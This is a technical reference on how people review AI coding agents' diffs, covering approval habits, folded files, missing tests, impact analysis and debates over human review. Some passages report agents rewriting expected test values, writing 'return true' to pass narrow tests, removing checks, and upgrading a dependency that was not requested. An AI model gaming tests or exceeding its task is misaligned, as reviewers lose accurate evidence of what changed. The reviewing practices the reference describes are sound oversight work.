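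Choosing by file doesn't solve the problem, because a rename often affects several files. An editor could instead group edits by what they define and use, as ClusterChanges did for pull requests. Otherwise, the reviewer has to find the links:

1. **Read the whole diff before undoing anything.**
2. **Search for whatever the unwanted edit defines or changes.** Keep or undo the linked edits together.
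3. **Run the tests on what remains.** After an undo, the files contain only the edits that the reviewer kept. After staging, they still contain the other edits too, so the tests would check the wrong version. `git stash push --keep-index --include-untracked` sets the unstaged edits and new files aside until after the commit.
4. **Check the selection.** As the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes, `git diff --staged` shows exactly what the commit will contain.
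5. **Tell the agent what is gone.** VS Code's Undo doesn't rewind the conversation, so the agent may continue as if its edit were still there.

If an unwanted edit is connected to a lot of other code, asking the agent to correct it is usually safer than rejecting it alone. The agent can adjust the connected code and rerun the tests, but the reviewer then has to read the new edits.

### How often people approve without looking

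Most of the public data comes from Anthropic and mixes edits with commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. Most prompts probably concern harmless actions, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented before starting work. They seem to examine plans more closely, although some may have rejected a plan just to refine it.

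Many people stop answering prompts as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of them, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. But the figures don't show how many bad edits people noticed, because people interrupted for various reasons. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

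Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse* that the share of Cursor developers who let agents commit without a manual step rose from 10 percent to around 40 percent in a month. He describes these developers as no longer checking the code personally, but some may still read it in the pull request.

### Edits and commands need separate checks

An unwanted edit usually does no harm until someone runs or merges it, and until then it is easy to undo. A command, however, can delete a database or send a private file to a stranger as soon as it runs. Claude Code's auto mode has a second model examine most commands but lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, on the grounds that people can review those edits through version control.

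The boundary between edits and commands is not always clear. The `acceptEdits` mode also approves some commands inside the project folder, including `rm`, which deletes files. Git can't restore a deleted file that nobody had staged or committed. An edit to a test script takes effect as soon as the agent runs the tests. VS Code can require approval before the agent edits particular files, and its documentation gives the example of `.env` files, which often hold passwords.

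Developers who carefully review agents' code may still approve agents' commands without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers, of whom 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code. Of these, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial one. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review.

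To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt per session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, but the gap is still very large. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode would have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

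### Reviewing each edit or the whole result

The main advantage of approving edits as they arrive is that a person can stop the agent before it builds on a mistake. But an early edit often makes sense only together with later ones. For example, a reviewer who is asked to approve renaming a function to `net_price` can't yet see whether the agent will update the callers. The reviewer may also spend time on code that the agent soon replaces.

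People who see repeated prompts can get into the habit of clicking through them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Part of the drop could be because people who click quickly get through more prompts. There seems to be no similar experiment on edits, but a long series of small, mostly correct diffs could well have the same effect.

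Prompts also interrupt other work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) is a five-day study of an AI assistant that offered unrequested suggestions in an editor. Developers were most receptive at natural breaks, such as a commit, and often found suggestions disruptive while they were writing code. Only eight of the initial 18 machines were still active on the last day. Suggestions are also easier to ignore than requests for approval. Approving every edit is even less practical for someone running several agents. Among Cursor's most engaged users, 86.6 percent started a chat while another agent was running.

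Reviewing the whole result avoids these problems, but there may be too many changes to read at once. The Cursor user's session had 1,594 changed lines, which would take about eight hours to read at 200 lines an hour. A good compromise is for the reviewer to approve a plan, let the agent finish one small step and run the tests, and then read the diff for that step. This way, the reviewer sees complete edits, and the agent can't go far in the wrong direction.

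### Telling one's own edits from the agent's

When a person and an agent work on the same files, the diff can mix their edits. For *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo interviewed eight developers in their twenties about working with AI assistants. One was annoyed when AI code ended up among their own uncommitted edits, because the two were hard to separate later. Another wanted to see which sections were handwritten and which prompt had produced the rest.

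Commits can keep the two apart, but the interviewees found them poorly suited to small, frequent and often temporary edits. One tried to commit after every AI change but often forgot. When a later prompt broke something, another had to roll back all the AI changes since the last commit, including code that had worked.

EvoGraph is a VS Code extension that saves a checkpoint after each prompt and each time the user applies AI code. Users can also save their own edits as checkpoints. In its review mode, the AI's lines are blue and the user's are green, and hovering over a line shows the checkpoint it came from. Twenty participants tried EvoGraph and a plain chat assistant on two short tasks, and found changes easier to trace with EvoGraph. The plain assistant lacked both EvoGraph's history graph and its review mode, so the benefit may not come from the colors. The study also didn't measure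 whether participants found more defects.

Current editors offer partial solutions. The Codex app normally shows all uncommitted changes, whoever made them, but the user can limit the view to those from the agent's last turn. In the Cursor thread *Diff-iculty seeing what's changing*, a user distinguishes the diff since the last commit from the smaller diff after each message. The smaller diff is better for checking what the agent just did, but it can hide how several accepted edits work together. The reviewer should therefore read the larger one before committing.

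The simplest precaution is for users to commit their own work before giving the agent a task, and to avoid editing those files until it finishes. The agent can also work on its own branch in a separate folder, which Git calls a worktree. Either way, the diff contains only the agent's edits.

### When to approve each edit

Approving each edit before the agent writes it suits short tasks in files where a mistake would take effect immediately or be hard to undo, such as the settings of a running service. It can also help someone learning the code who wants to follow every step. For most other work, reviewing each finished step as a whole is better, with a separate check for risky commands. Undoing single edits is most useful for removing something self-contained, such as an unnecessary comment or an unrelated cleanup.

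## Finding changes that the diff view does not show

Someone who reads every line on the screen can still miss part of an agent's change. GitHub and GitLab collapse long or generated files, and no diff includes code that the agent should have changed but didn't. New commits can arrive after approval, and some effects of an agent's work are not recorded in any file. Reviewers can also miss changes in other formats, such as a spreadsheet formula that changes while its value stays the same, or a contract edit made with change tracking off.

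### Files that the platform folds or cuts off

Both sites stop displaying a diff when it gets too big. GitHub's *Repository limits* and GitLab's *Diff limits administration* give these figures:

| | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Appears without a click | Up to 400 lines and 20 KB per file | Diffs under 5,000 lines, 100 files and 20 KB |
| Largest diff | 20,000 lines or 1 MB | 50,000 lines, 1,000 files or 200 KB |
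| Beyond that | The rest does not appear | A "Too large" label, with no way to expand the diff |

The GitLab figures are defaults for organizations that run their own server, and an administrator can raise them. At 40 characters a line, 20 KB is about 500 lines, so GitLab may start folding files long before a diff reaches 5,000 lines. GitHub's documentation also lists a limit of 300 files, but GitHub (2025) announced an increase to 1,000 for its new review page.

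GitLab's limits and most of GitHub's also apply to diffs that programs fetch through the site's API, so an AI reviewer that gets the diff this way may miss the same files as a person. GitHub (2026) warns that in its mode for very large pull requests, the browser's search may also miss a function name that is in the change, because the page doesn't load the whole diff at once.

Both sites also fold files that they classify as generated, whatever their size. GitLab's *Changes in merge requests* lists lock files, minified code and the `node_modules` folder, on the grounds that they rarely need review. GitHub identifies generated files with a program called Linguist. According to RubyDoc.info's *Class: Linguist::Generated*, it recognizes the lock files of npm, pnpm, Cargo and many other package managers, but not `yarn.lock`. The same dependency upgrade can therefore appear in full in one project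 and be folded to a single line in another. Projects can adjust the folding in a file called `.gitattributes`, so a reviewer should ask about any edit to that file.

The simplest check is to list the changes on one's own computer, where these limits don't apply:

```
git diff --stat main...agent-branch
git diff --summary main...agent-branch
```

The first command lists every changed file with its number of changed lines. The second lists new, deleted and renamed files, along with changes of file type or permission. Some of these changes need a closer look because the diff gives so little detail:

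| Change | What the diff displays | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Binary file, such as a compiled program | A notice that the files differ | Rebuild it from source and compare |
| File permission | The old and new mode, such as 100644 and 100755 | Ask why the file now has to be executable |
| Symbolic link, a file that points to another path | The old and new path | Open the file it now points to |
| Submodule, a fixed version of another repository | Two commit identifiers | Fetch both versions and run `git diff --submodule=diff` |
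| Whitespace, with the hiding option on | Nothing | Turn the option off |

People can also use hidden characters to disguise a change, so a reviewer who sees GitHub's warning about them should not approve the file until someone has explained why they are there.

### Existing code that the agent should have used

In the project em, an agent changed a file called `swapParent.ts`, and a reviewer replied, "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function was already in another file that the pull request didn't touch, so the reviewer had to know about it.

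Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, looked for such comments among 92,042 that people had left on agents' pull requests. Reviewers named existing code or files outside the change in 6.5 percent of the comments. The method misses many references, and correcting roughly for its published error rates gives about 9 percent. Some of these comments only mention a file in passing and do not point out duplication. Comments on human-written changes in the same repositories showed a similar pattern, with no robust difference between the two groups.

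*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did find a difference between agents and people, but in a single repository. The study examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a framework for building agents. A model converted each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, so that similar functions have similar numbers. The researchers excluded functions that a pull request had only moved or renamed, compared the remaining new functions with the existing ones, and scored each pull request by its closest match. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's averaged 0.15. A pull request with many new functions has more chances of a close match, so the gap may partly reflect how much code each group added.

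Huang and colleagues also classified the emotions in review comments on a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's changes. The researchers suggest that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* goes further, saying that reviewers feel better about approving such code. The study doesn't show this, because it measured only the tone of comments, and people may just be less inclined to get angry at a program. It also did not check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates.

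Duplicated code can build up over a series of tasks. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of five tasks in Python libraries. They counted an existing function as duplicated if the agent's new code did not call it but did call at least 80 percent of the functions that the existing function relies on. The share of series containing a duplicate rose from 14 percent after the first task to 51 percent after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The agents also read fewer of the relevant library functions, from 84 percent during the first task to 35 percent during the fifth.

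One agent reused 68 percent of its own earlier functions when the request listed them and encouraged reuse, compared with 30 percent when the request didn't mention them, so naming the relevant functions in the request is worth trying.

GitHub's guide recommends searching the repository for an equivalent of every new helper. The agent may have chosen a different name from the existing one, so it also helps to search for the library functions that the helper calls and any unusual constants in it.

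### Callers, error handling and tests that are missing

A change can also be incomplete because other code must change with it. The timeout patch discussed earlier makes `fetch_rates` raise an error when the rate service does not respond for five seconds. If the checkout page has no code to handle that error, it will now crash instead of waiting. The checkout page isn't in the diff, but `git grep -n "fetch_rates(" agent-branch` lists every place that calls the function by name. Impact analysis can also find less direct dependencies.

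The reviewer should ask what happens if each new request to a network, file or database fails. The easiest way to notice missing tests is to go through the changed conditions and look for a test of each. When an agent claims to have fixed a bug, GitHub's guide advises reviewers to require a test that fails on the old code. The guide also treats any weakening of the automated checks as a reason to stop, because the checks can still pass after an agent has removed a test or lowered the required coverage.

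### Commits added after the approval

An approval applies to the version that the reviewer read. The agent may add commits later, for example to fix a failed check or to answer another reviewer. GitHub and GitLab both have a setting that cancels approvals when new commits arrive, and teams that use agents should turn it on.

A reviewer who has had the page open for a while may also be reading an old version, since GitHub's page has a Refresh button for loading new changes. On a second visit, the reviewer can limit the diff to the later commits with the commit selector that GitHub (2025) added. GitLab removes the "Viewed" mark from a file when its contents change.

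A reviewer who has recorded the identifier of the approved commit, say `3f2a9c1`, can run `git diff 3f2a9c1 agent-branch` to see everything that has changed since. If the author has rebased the branch after approval, that diff will also include other people's work. In that case `git range-diff main 3f2a9c1 agent-branch` is better because it compares the old and new versions of the author's own commits.

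### Two changes that work alone but fail together

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which two agents start from the same version of a program. One adds a cache that keeps each price in memory after the first lookup, and makes the existing update function clear the old price. The other adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change is correct on its own, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But if someone has already looked up a price of 100 and a bulk update then changes it to 80, later lookups still return 100, because the new function doesn't clear the cache.

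Nobody knows how common such failures are. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to the web framework Django, and only one of 834 runs produced a test that passed with each change alone and failed with both. These pairs came from merged pull requests, whose authors and reviewers may already have made them compatible. When the researchers designed tasks to clash, 105 of 108 runs failed this way. An accurate description of the other change prevented most of these failures.

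*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that 79.4 percent of agents' pull requests overlap in time with other pull requests. When the researchers merged 747 pairs, Git reported conflicts in 19.8 percent of pairs by the same agent and 41.7 percent of pairs by different agents. Someone has to resolve those conflicts, but Git gives no warning when two pull requests merge cleanly and still don't work together.

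The main defense is to run the tests on the combined code, either in a merge queue or by requiring each branch to be up to date with the main branch before it merges. This helps only if a test covers the combination. In the price example, a test would have to look up a price, run the bulk update and look up the price again. Such a test may not exist, so it also helps to read what others have merged into the same files since the agent started, which `git log -p agent-branch..main -- prices.py` shows.

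### Effects outside the files

Agents also run commands, and these can change things that Git doesn't track. Suppose an agent adds a column directly to the test database and installs a package. The new code works and passes its tests on that computer. But the pull request contains no migration (a script that makes the same change to other databases) and doesn't add the package to the project's requirements, so the program fails on other computers.

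Building the branch on a clean machine with a new database would expose both omissions. It would not reveal deleted records, sent emails or altered cloud settings, and rejecting the pull request would not undo them. To find these, the reviewer needs the commands from the agent's session and the logs of any systems the agent could reach. On the agent's machine, `git status --ignored` also lists files that Git ignores, such as local settings. Teams can avoid much of this work by giving the agent a disposable database and no passwords for live systems.

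### A checklist

1. List every changed file locally and compare the list with the review page.
2. Open each folded file, or use a program to check it.
3. Look for changes to binary files, permissions, links, submodules and whitespace.
4. Search for existing equivalents of new helpers and for callers of changed functions.
5. Make sure that tests cover the new behavior and that all the old checks still run.
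6. Read the agent's commands and test the branch on a clean machine.
7. Note which commit the approval covers, and read anything added later.
8. Test the change together with the latest main branch before merging.

### A short diff with a long lock file

Suppose someone asks an agent to write the dates on invoices as "3 April 2026" in place of "03/04/2026". The review page displays 40 changed lines and a folded lock file. The local list of changes (invented, like the rest of this example) gives the full size:

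```
 package-lock.json    | 6000 ++++++++++++++++++++++++++--
 src/invoice.js       |   28 +-
 test/invoice.test.js |   12 +
 3 files changed, 5790 insertions(+), 250 deletions(-)
```

The visible lines are less than 1 percent of the change. Instead of reading the lock file, the reviewer lists the project's direct dependencies, which are the packages that it asks for by name. They run `npm ls --package-lock-only --depth=0` on the main branch and on the agent's branch, then compare the results:

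```diff
-├── pdf-writer@2.4.1
+├── pdf-writer@2.9.0
```

The agent has upgraded one direct dependency, `pdf-writer`. The project's `package.json` accepts any version from 2.4.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0, so the agent didn't have to edit that file, and the visible diff doesn't show the upgrade. Regenerating the lock file might not expose it either, because the new version is within the accepted range.

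Running the command again with `--all` instead of `--depth=0` shows that version 2.9.0 brings in 390 other packages, which account for nearly all of the 6,000 lines. Searching the lock file for `hasInstallScript` shows that one of them runs its own code during installation.

Neither the request nor the 40 visible lines seem to need any of this. According to the session record, the agent ran `npm update pdf-writer` while investigating a failed test. The reviewer therefore asks for the old lock file to be restored with `git restore --source=main package-lock.json`, followed by a clean installation with `npm ci` and another test run. If the tests pass, only the 40 lines remain to review. If they fail, the upgrade should go into its own pull request, where someone can find out what the installation script does.

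## Adding tests and impact analysis to the diff

Running a program shows what it does only for the inputs someone tries. In the late-fee example at the start of this reference, tests at 10 and 45 days would pass before and after the agent changed `>` to `>=`. Only a test at exactly 30 days would fail.

Running code is better than reading the diff for finding problems outside it, such as the refund code that still called a function under its old name. Reading is better for finding problems that no test covers, such as a missing permission check, a feature nobody requested or code that will be hard to maintain.

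### What a passing test run covers

Tests can pass without running any of the new code. Diff coverage measures how much of it they ran:

diff coverage = new or altered lines that the tests ran / all new or altered lines that can run

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured test coverage of the new code in 1,877 merged agent pull requests. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the new lines in Java but only 27 percent in Python. They ran none of the new lines in 65 percent of the Python pull requests.

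Agents often included tests in their pull requests, but the tests raised coverage in only 36 percent of these cases in Java and 23 percent in Python. In some of the others, existing tests already ran every new line, so coverage could not rise. But in three quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain, the added tests ran code other than the new lines. Coverage was weakest in error-handling blocks, where tests missed 81 percent of the new Python lines.

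The study has no human baseline, so the low figures may reflect the projects more than the agents. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 40 percent of respondents said that the pull requests they saw lacked evidence of adequate testing at least half the time. As many respondents said this had become more common since AI-assisted authoring began as said it had become less common.

Full coverage is still weak evidence, because a test can run a line without checking the result. This (invented) test runs both of the new lines in the late-fee patch:

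```python
def test_late_fee():
    late_fee(45, 100)
```

A test that doesn't check the program's result fails only if the program crashes. Researchers call the part of a test that decides whether a result is right its oracle, which is usually an assertion such as `assert late_fee(45, 100) == 5`. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found strong oracles in only 18 to 67 percent of agents' new test files, depending on the agent. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) found that agents' tests contain assertions more often than people's do. Both findings can be true, because an assertion can be weak, and agents may do better than people and still write many weak tests.

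### Running the old and new versions on the same inputs

A reviewer can find changes in behavior without knowing the right answers in advance, by giving both versions the same inputs and comparing the results. For a balance of 100, the two versions of `late_fee` return:

| Days | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 5 |
| 31 | 5 | 5 |

The old and new versions should produce the same outputs after a refactoring, while after any other change the reviewer checks each difference against the request. Good test inputs include the values on either side of every limit, empty and negative values, and real past cases. Both runs need the same date, random numbers and starting data, or the results will differ for unrelated reasons. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that was already in the old version.

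A language model can search for inputs that reveal differences between two patches. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) had a model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. They compared agents' patches with the developers' fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects that scores agents by running tests. All the agents' patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 29.6 percent behaved differently from the developers' fixes. The researchers examined 77 of these patches and judged 28.6 percent of those 77 to be certainly wrong. Most of the others were harmless or hard to judge because the issue was vague.

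One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. It wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. A generated test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version rejected and the agent's version accepted.

Reviewers usually have no correct patch to compare against, but they can ask a separate agent for tests that give different results on the old and new code. They then have to decide which differences are intended.

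Some agents also supply screenshots or a recording of the running program. These can reveal a broken layout that is hard to spot in code, but they show only the steps and data the agent chose, and they may predate its last commit. A recording is more useful if it shows the problem in the old version and then the same steps in the new one. For an important change, the reviewer should repeat the steps with different data.

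### Tracing what a change can affect

Change impact analysis finds the code and tests that a change might affect. It uses a call graph, which records which functions call which others. In this (invented) graph, each arrow points from a caller to the function it calls:

```
test_fee    -> late_fee
test_total  -> invoice_total  -> late_fee
test_report -> monthly_report -> invoice_total
               preview_page   -> late_fee
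test_login  -> login
```

If an agent changes `late_fee`, the analysis works backward along the arrows:

1. **List the changed functions.** Here there is only `late_fee`.
2. **Find their direct callers.** These are `invoice_total` and `preview_page`, along with the test `test_fee`.
3. **Find the callers of those functions, and repeat until nothing new appears.** This adds `monthly_report`, `test_total` and `test_report`.
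4. **Run the tests on the list.** `test_login` is not on it and can wait.
5. **Look for affected code that no test reaches.** The reviewer should read `preview_page` or ask for a test of it.

The analysis reports too much when a function calls the changed code but the change can't affect it. If `monthly_report` covers only customers who pay within a week, a new rule for day 30 won't affect it. A change to a widely used function, such as one that writes log messages, can put nearly every test on the list.

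Impact analysis that follows visible calls misses code that is connected in other ways. For example, a nightly job might read fees that `invoice_total` saved in a database, or a settings file might name a function to run. Recording the calls made during a test run finds some of these links, but only those that the tests use.

Skipping tests can let defects through. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other test files, 7.8 percent of the patches that had passed now failed. A selected set of tests is good for quick feedback while an agent works, but the full set should run before the merge.

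### How many passing patches are wrong

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 20 percent are defective. The tests pass 95 percent of the correct patches and 50 percent of the defective ones:

| | Correct | Defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Tests fail | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| All patches | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 patches that pass, 100 are defective, or about 12 percent. This share depends heavily on how many defective patches the tests let through. If the tests pass only 10 percent of the defective patches, the share falls to under 3 percent (20/780). If they pass 90 percent, it rises to 19 percent (180/940), and the reviewer learns almost nothing from a pass.

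Agents often revise a failing patch until it passes. If all 140 failing patches pass after revision, but the agent has repaired only half of the defective ones among them, 150 of the 1,000 patches (15 percent) are still defective, even though the reviewer sees only passing tests.

Measured rates are in a similar range. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual check of 251 patches written by an agent using GPT-4, which found that 12.75 percent were wrong but passed the tests. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20 percent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

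They strengthened the tests in two stages, first adding tests for code near the change that the old tests had not run. They then had a model write incorrect patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. In one example from Django, the program had to convert a password to text before sending it to another program. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches that didn't convert other values, such as numbers, still passed.

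Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from a pull request may require one particular solution. Yu and colleagues used models to find and loosen such tests, but some of the rejected patches may still have been acceptable. Newer agents may also write fewer wrong patches.

Maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68 percent of a set of human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

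Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code, but others only for poor code quality, so the result doesn't mean that half the patches were wrong. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, unlike human authors. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure is an outdated estimate of what current agents can do.

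### Tests that the same agent wrote or changed

An agent that misunderstands a rule will probably write the same misunderstanding into its tests. It can also change an existing test to fit its code:

```diff
 def test_fee_on_day_30():
-    assert late_fee(30, 100) == 0
+    assert late_fee(30, 100) == 5
```

All the tests now pass, but this diff shows that a customer who owed nothing on day 30 now owes 5. That is much easier to notice than one extra character in a condition, which is another reason to read changed tests before the code.

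Such edits seem to be uncommon. Milanese et al. found that existing tests rarely lose their assertions. Most of the losses were in a few projects, and in some of those they happened far more often with agents than with people. The study counted missing assertions, so it would not have counted the edit above, which only changes the expected value.

Running different combinations of tests and code can separate the agent's claims from independent evidence:

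| Tests | Code | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Tests that were failing before the agent started |
| Old | New | Existing behavior that has changed |
| New | Old | At least one failure, if the agent claims to have fixed a bug |
| New | New | The result that the agent usually reports |

The second row would have exposed the late-fee mistake even if nobody had read the edited test. A failure in that row is not always a defect, because the request may have called for the new behavior.

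Reading tests first helps people find more of the bugs in them, as mentioned earlier, but it also has a cost. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, had 92 people, mostly developers, review changes to a small game in which most of the bugs and maintainability problems were planted. A tool showed them the tests first, the main code first or only the main code:

| Mean share found | Tests first | Main code first | Main code only |
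|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the main code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems in the main code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% | Not shown |
| Maintainability problems in the tests | 18% | 13% | Not shown |

Reviewers who started with the tests found more bugs in the tests but missed more of the maintainability problems in the main code. No other differences were statistically significant. The trade seems worthwhile for an agent's change, because a bad test can hide a bug from everyone who later relies on that test, and AI reviewers can look for some of the maintainability problems.

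Few developers start with the tests. In a separate survey of 103 developers, 18 percent always or almost always did, and 40 percent never or almost never did. Many considered tests less important or wanted to understand the code first. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) repeats an older study's finding that test files get less discussion than other code. Automation may make this worse. In the findings quoted by FORRT's *When testing meets code review*, discussion of improving tests and finding defects declined further after projects began using GitHub's service for running tests automatically.

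### The dispute over reading code at all

Some companies no longer have people read the code. One rule for the AI team at StrongDM, which makes security software, is "Code must not be reviewed by humans". In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), McCarthy, the company's technology chief, admits that ordinary tests were not enough because agents took shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test. The team therefore writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the codebase. A model then estimates what share of the program's runs would satisfy a user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Jira so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures safely.

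Scenarios that the coding agent cannot access are better than tests that it can edit, but they cover only the situations that someone thought of. An average can also hide a rare disaster. A program that satisfies users in 99 percent of runs might delete their data in the rest. McCarthy gives no defect rates that would show how serious these problems are. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a different objection, that existing regulation is not ready for software whose behavior no human reviewer has checked.

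*The End of Code Review* argues more generally against human review. It claims that mistakes in agents' code are hard to see in a diff, so a person's approval gives false assurance, and that review queues will grow until people approve changes unread. It proposes that independent agents review most changes and that people review only high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

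The best reply is that agents may share blind spots. The essay's evidence of their ability includes SWE-bench scores above 80 percent, but Yu and colleagues showed how much such scores can overstate ability. The essay suggests requiring several different models to agree, which helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. People also make different mistakes from agents, so they can still catch defects that an agent misses, even if they find fewer overall.

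Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, and Brian Houck of DX agree that people can't read everything, but disagree about what review is for. Houck argues that it spreads knowledge, teaches junior engineers and gives a team shared ownership of its code, and that automating it to find defects faster could lose these benefits. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, replies that a finished pull request is a poor place to start teaching or discussing the design. Laycock would have people work in pairs and design together beforehand, automate routine checks, and read code only in exceptional cases, such as when it crosses a security boundary or the team is unsure of it.

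Newman and colleagues' survey partly supports both sides. Half of the respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28 percent disagreed, which suggests that the benefit Houck defends is already declining. But 44 percent said authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting, and only 20 percent disagreed. Teams that drop review in the hope of better conversations beforehand may therefore lose the review without gaining the conversations. Reading by exception also requires reviewers to recognize the exceptions, and they can easily miss a change from `>` to `>=` in a tidy-up.

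Other organizations require human review. According to Newman and colleagues, the guidelines of Debian, which produces a version of Linux, and OWASP, a software security organization, require it for every pull request, for reasons of security and responsibility. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* points out that many developers let agents run with the developer's full permissions and little oversight. Defra, the UK's environment department, calls human review of AI-generated code essential and requires a second reviewer for security-critical parts.

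A rule like this makes someone responsible, but it doesn't ensure that they read the changes. If reviewers approve changes unread because the queue is growing, their approval provides no protection. The rule works only if the team also limits the number and size of changes to what its reviewers can handle.

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) suggests deciding how closely to review a change by how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. This is better than applying one rule to all code. Tests and AI review can be enough for a prototype with no users, but a person should read changes to payments, permissions or stored data. Between these extremes, a team can let tests and agents approve most routine changes and have people read a random sample closely. If people find serious defects in the sample, the team should go back to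 reading that kind of change.

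## Comparing spreadsheets and data tables

People also use spreadsheets to set payments and budgets, but spreadsheets rarely come with tests, so reviewers depend even more on seeing what an agent changed. An ordinary diff is little help with an Excel workbook, because the file is a compressed archive and Git normally reports only that two versions differ. A reviewer can export each sheet as text, with one line per row, but the export usually keeps the displayed values and drops the formulas behind them. Adding a column then changes every line, and changing one tax rate can change hundreds of results, which look the same as hundreds of separate edits.

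### How to compare two versions of a workbook

Take an (invented) order sheet with quantities in column B, prices in column C and amounts in column D. The 500 orders are in rows 2 to 501, and the total is in D502. The first amount is `=B2*C2`, and the rows below contain copies of that formula. A program can compare two versions in four steps:

1. **Align the rows and columns.** The program can look for the longest common subsequence, as a line-based diff does, but with whole rows or columns as the items. It also has to match rows that are similar but not identical, for example by their order numbers. Without this step, one inserted row makes every cell below it look edited.
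2. **Compare formulas in relative notation.** This describes each reference by its distance from the formula. In Excel's version, called R1C1, `=B2*C2` in cell D2 becomes `=RC[-2]*RC[-1]`, which multiplies the cell two columns to the left by the cell one column to the left. A fixed reference such as `$F$1` becomes `R1C6`. That text does change when someone inserts a row above it, so the program has to use the alignment to recognize that the old F1 and the new F2 are the same cell.
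3. **Group copied formulas.** All 500 amounts have the same relative formula, so they form one block that the reviewer can read once.
4. **Separate edited cells from recalculated ones.** The program compares what each cell contains and what it displays:

| Formula or typed entry | Displayed value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Nothing |
| Same | Different | Excel recalculated the cell |
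| Different | Different | Someone edited the cell, with a visible effect |
| Different | Same | Someone edited the cell, with no visible effect yet |

Both copies of a workbook need recalculating before they are compared, because functions such as `TODAY` give new results without any edit, and some programs that agents use to edit workbooks save formulas without calculating their results.

### Inserting a row above 500 formulas

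Suppose the agent adds a missing order by inserting a row above the first one. Excel rewrites every formula below:

| Cell before and after | Ordinary notation before | Ordinary notation after | Relative notation, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2, now D3 | `=B2*C2` | `=B3*C3` | `=RC[-2]*RC[-1]` |
| D501, now D502 | `=B501*C501` | `=B502*C502` | `=RC[-2]*RC[-1]` |
| D502, now D503 | `=SUM(D2:D501)` | `=SUM(D3:D502)` | `=SUM(R[-500]C:R[-1]C)` |

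All 500 amount formulas and the total have changed in ordinary notation, but in relative notation the only difference is the new row.

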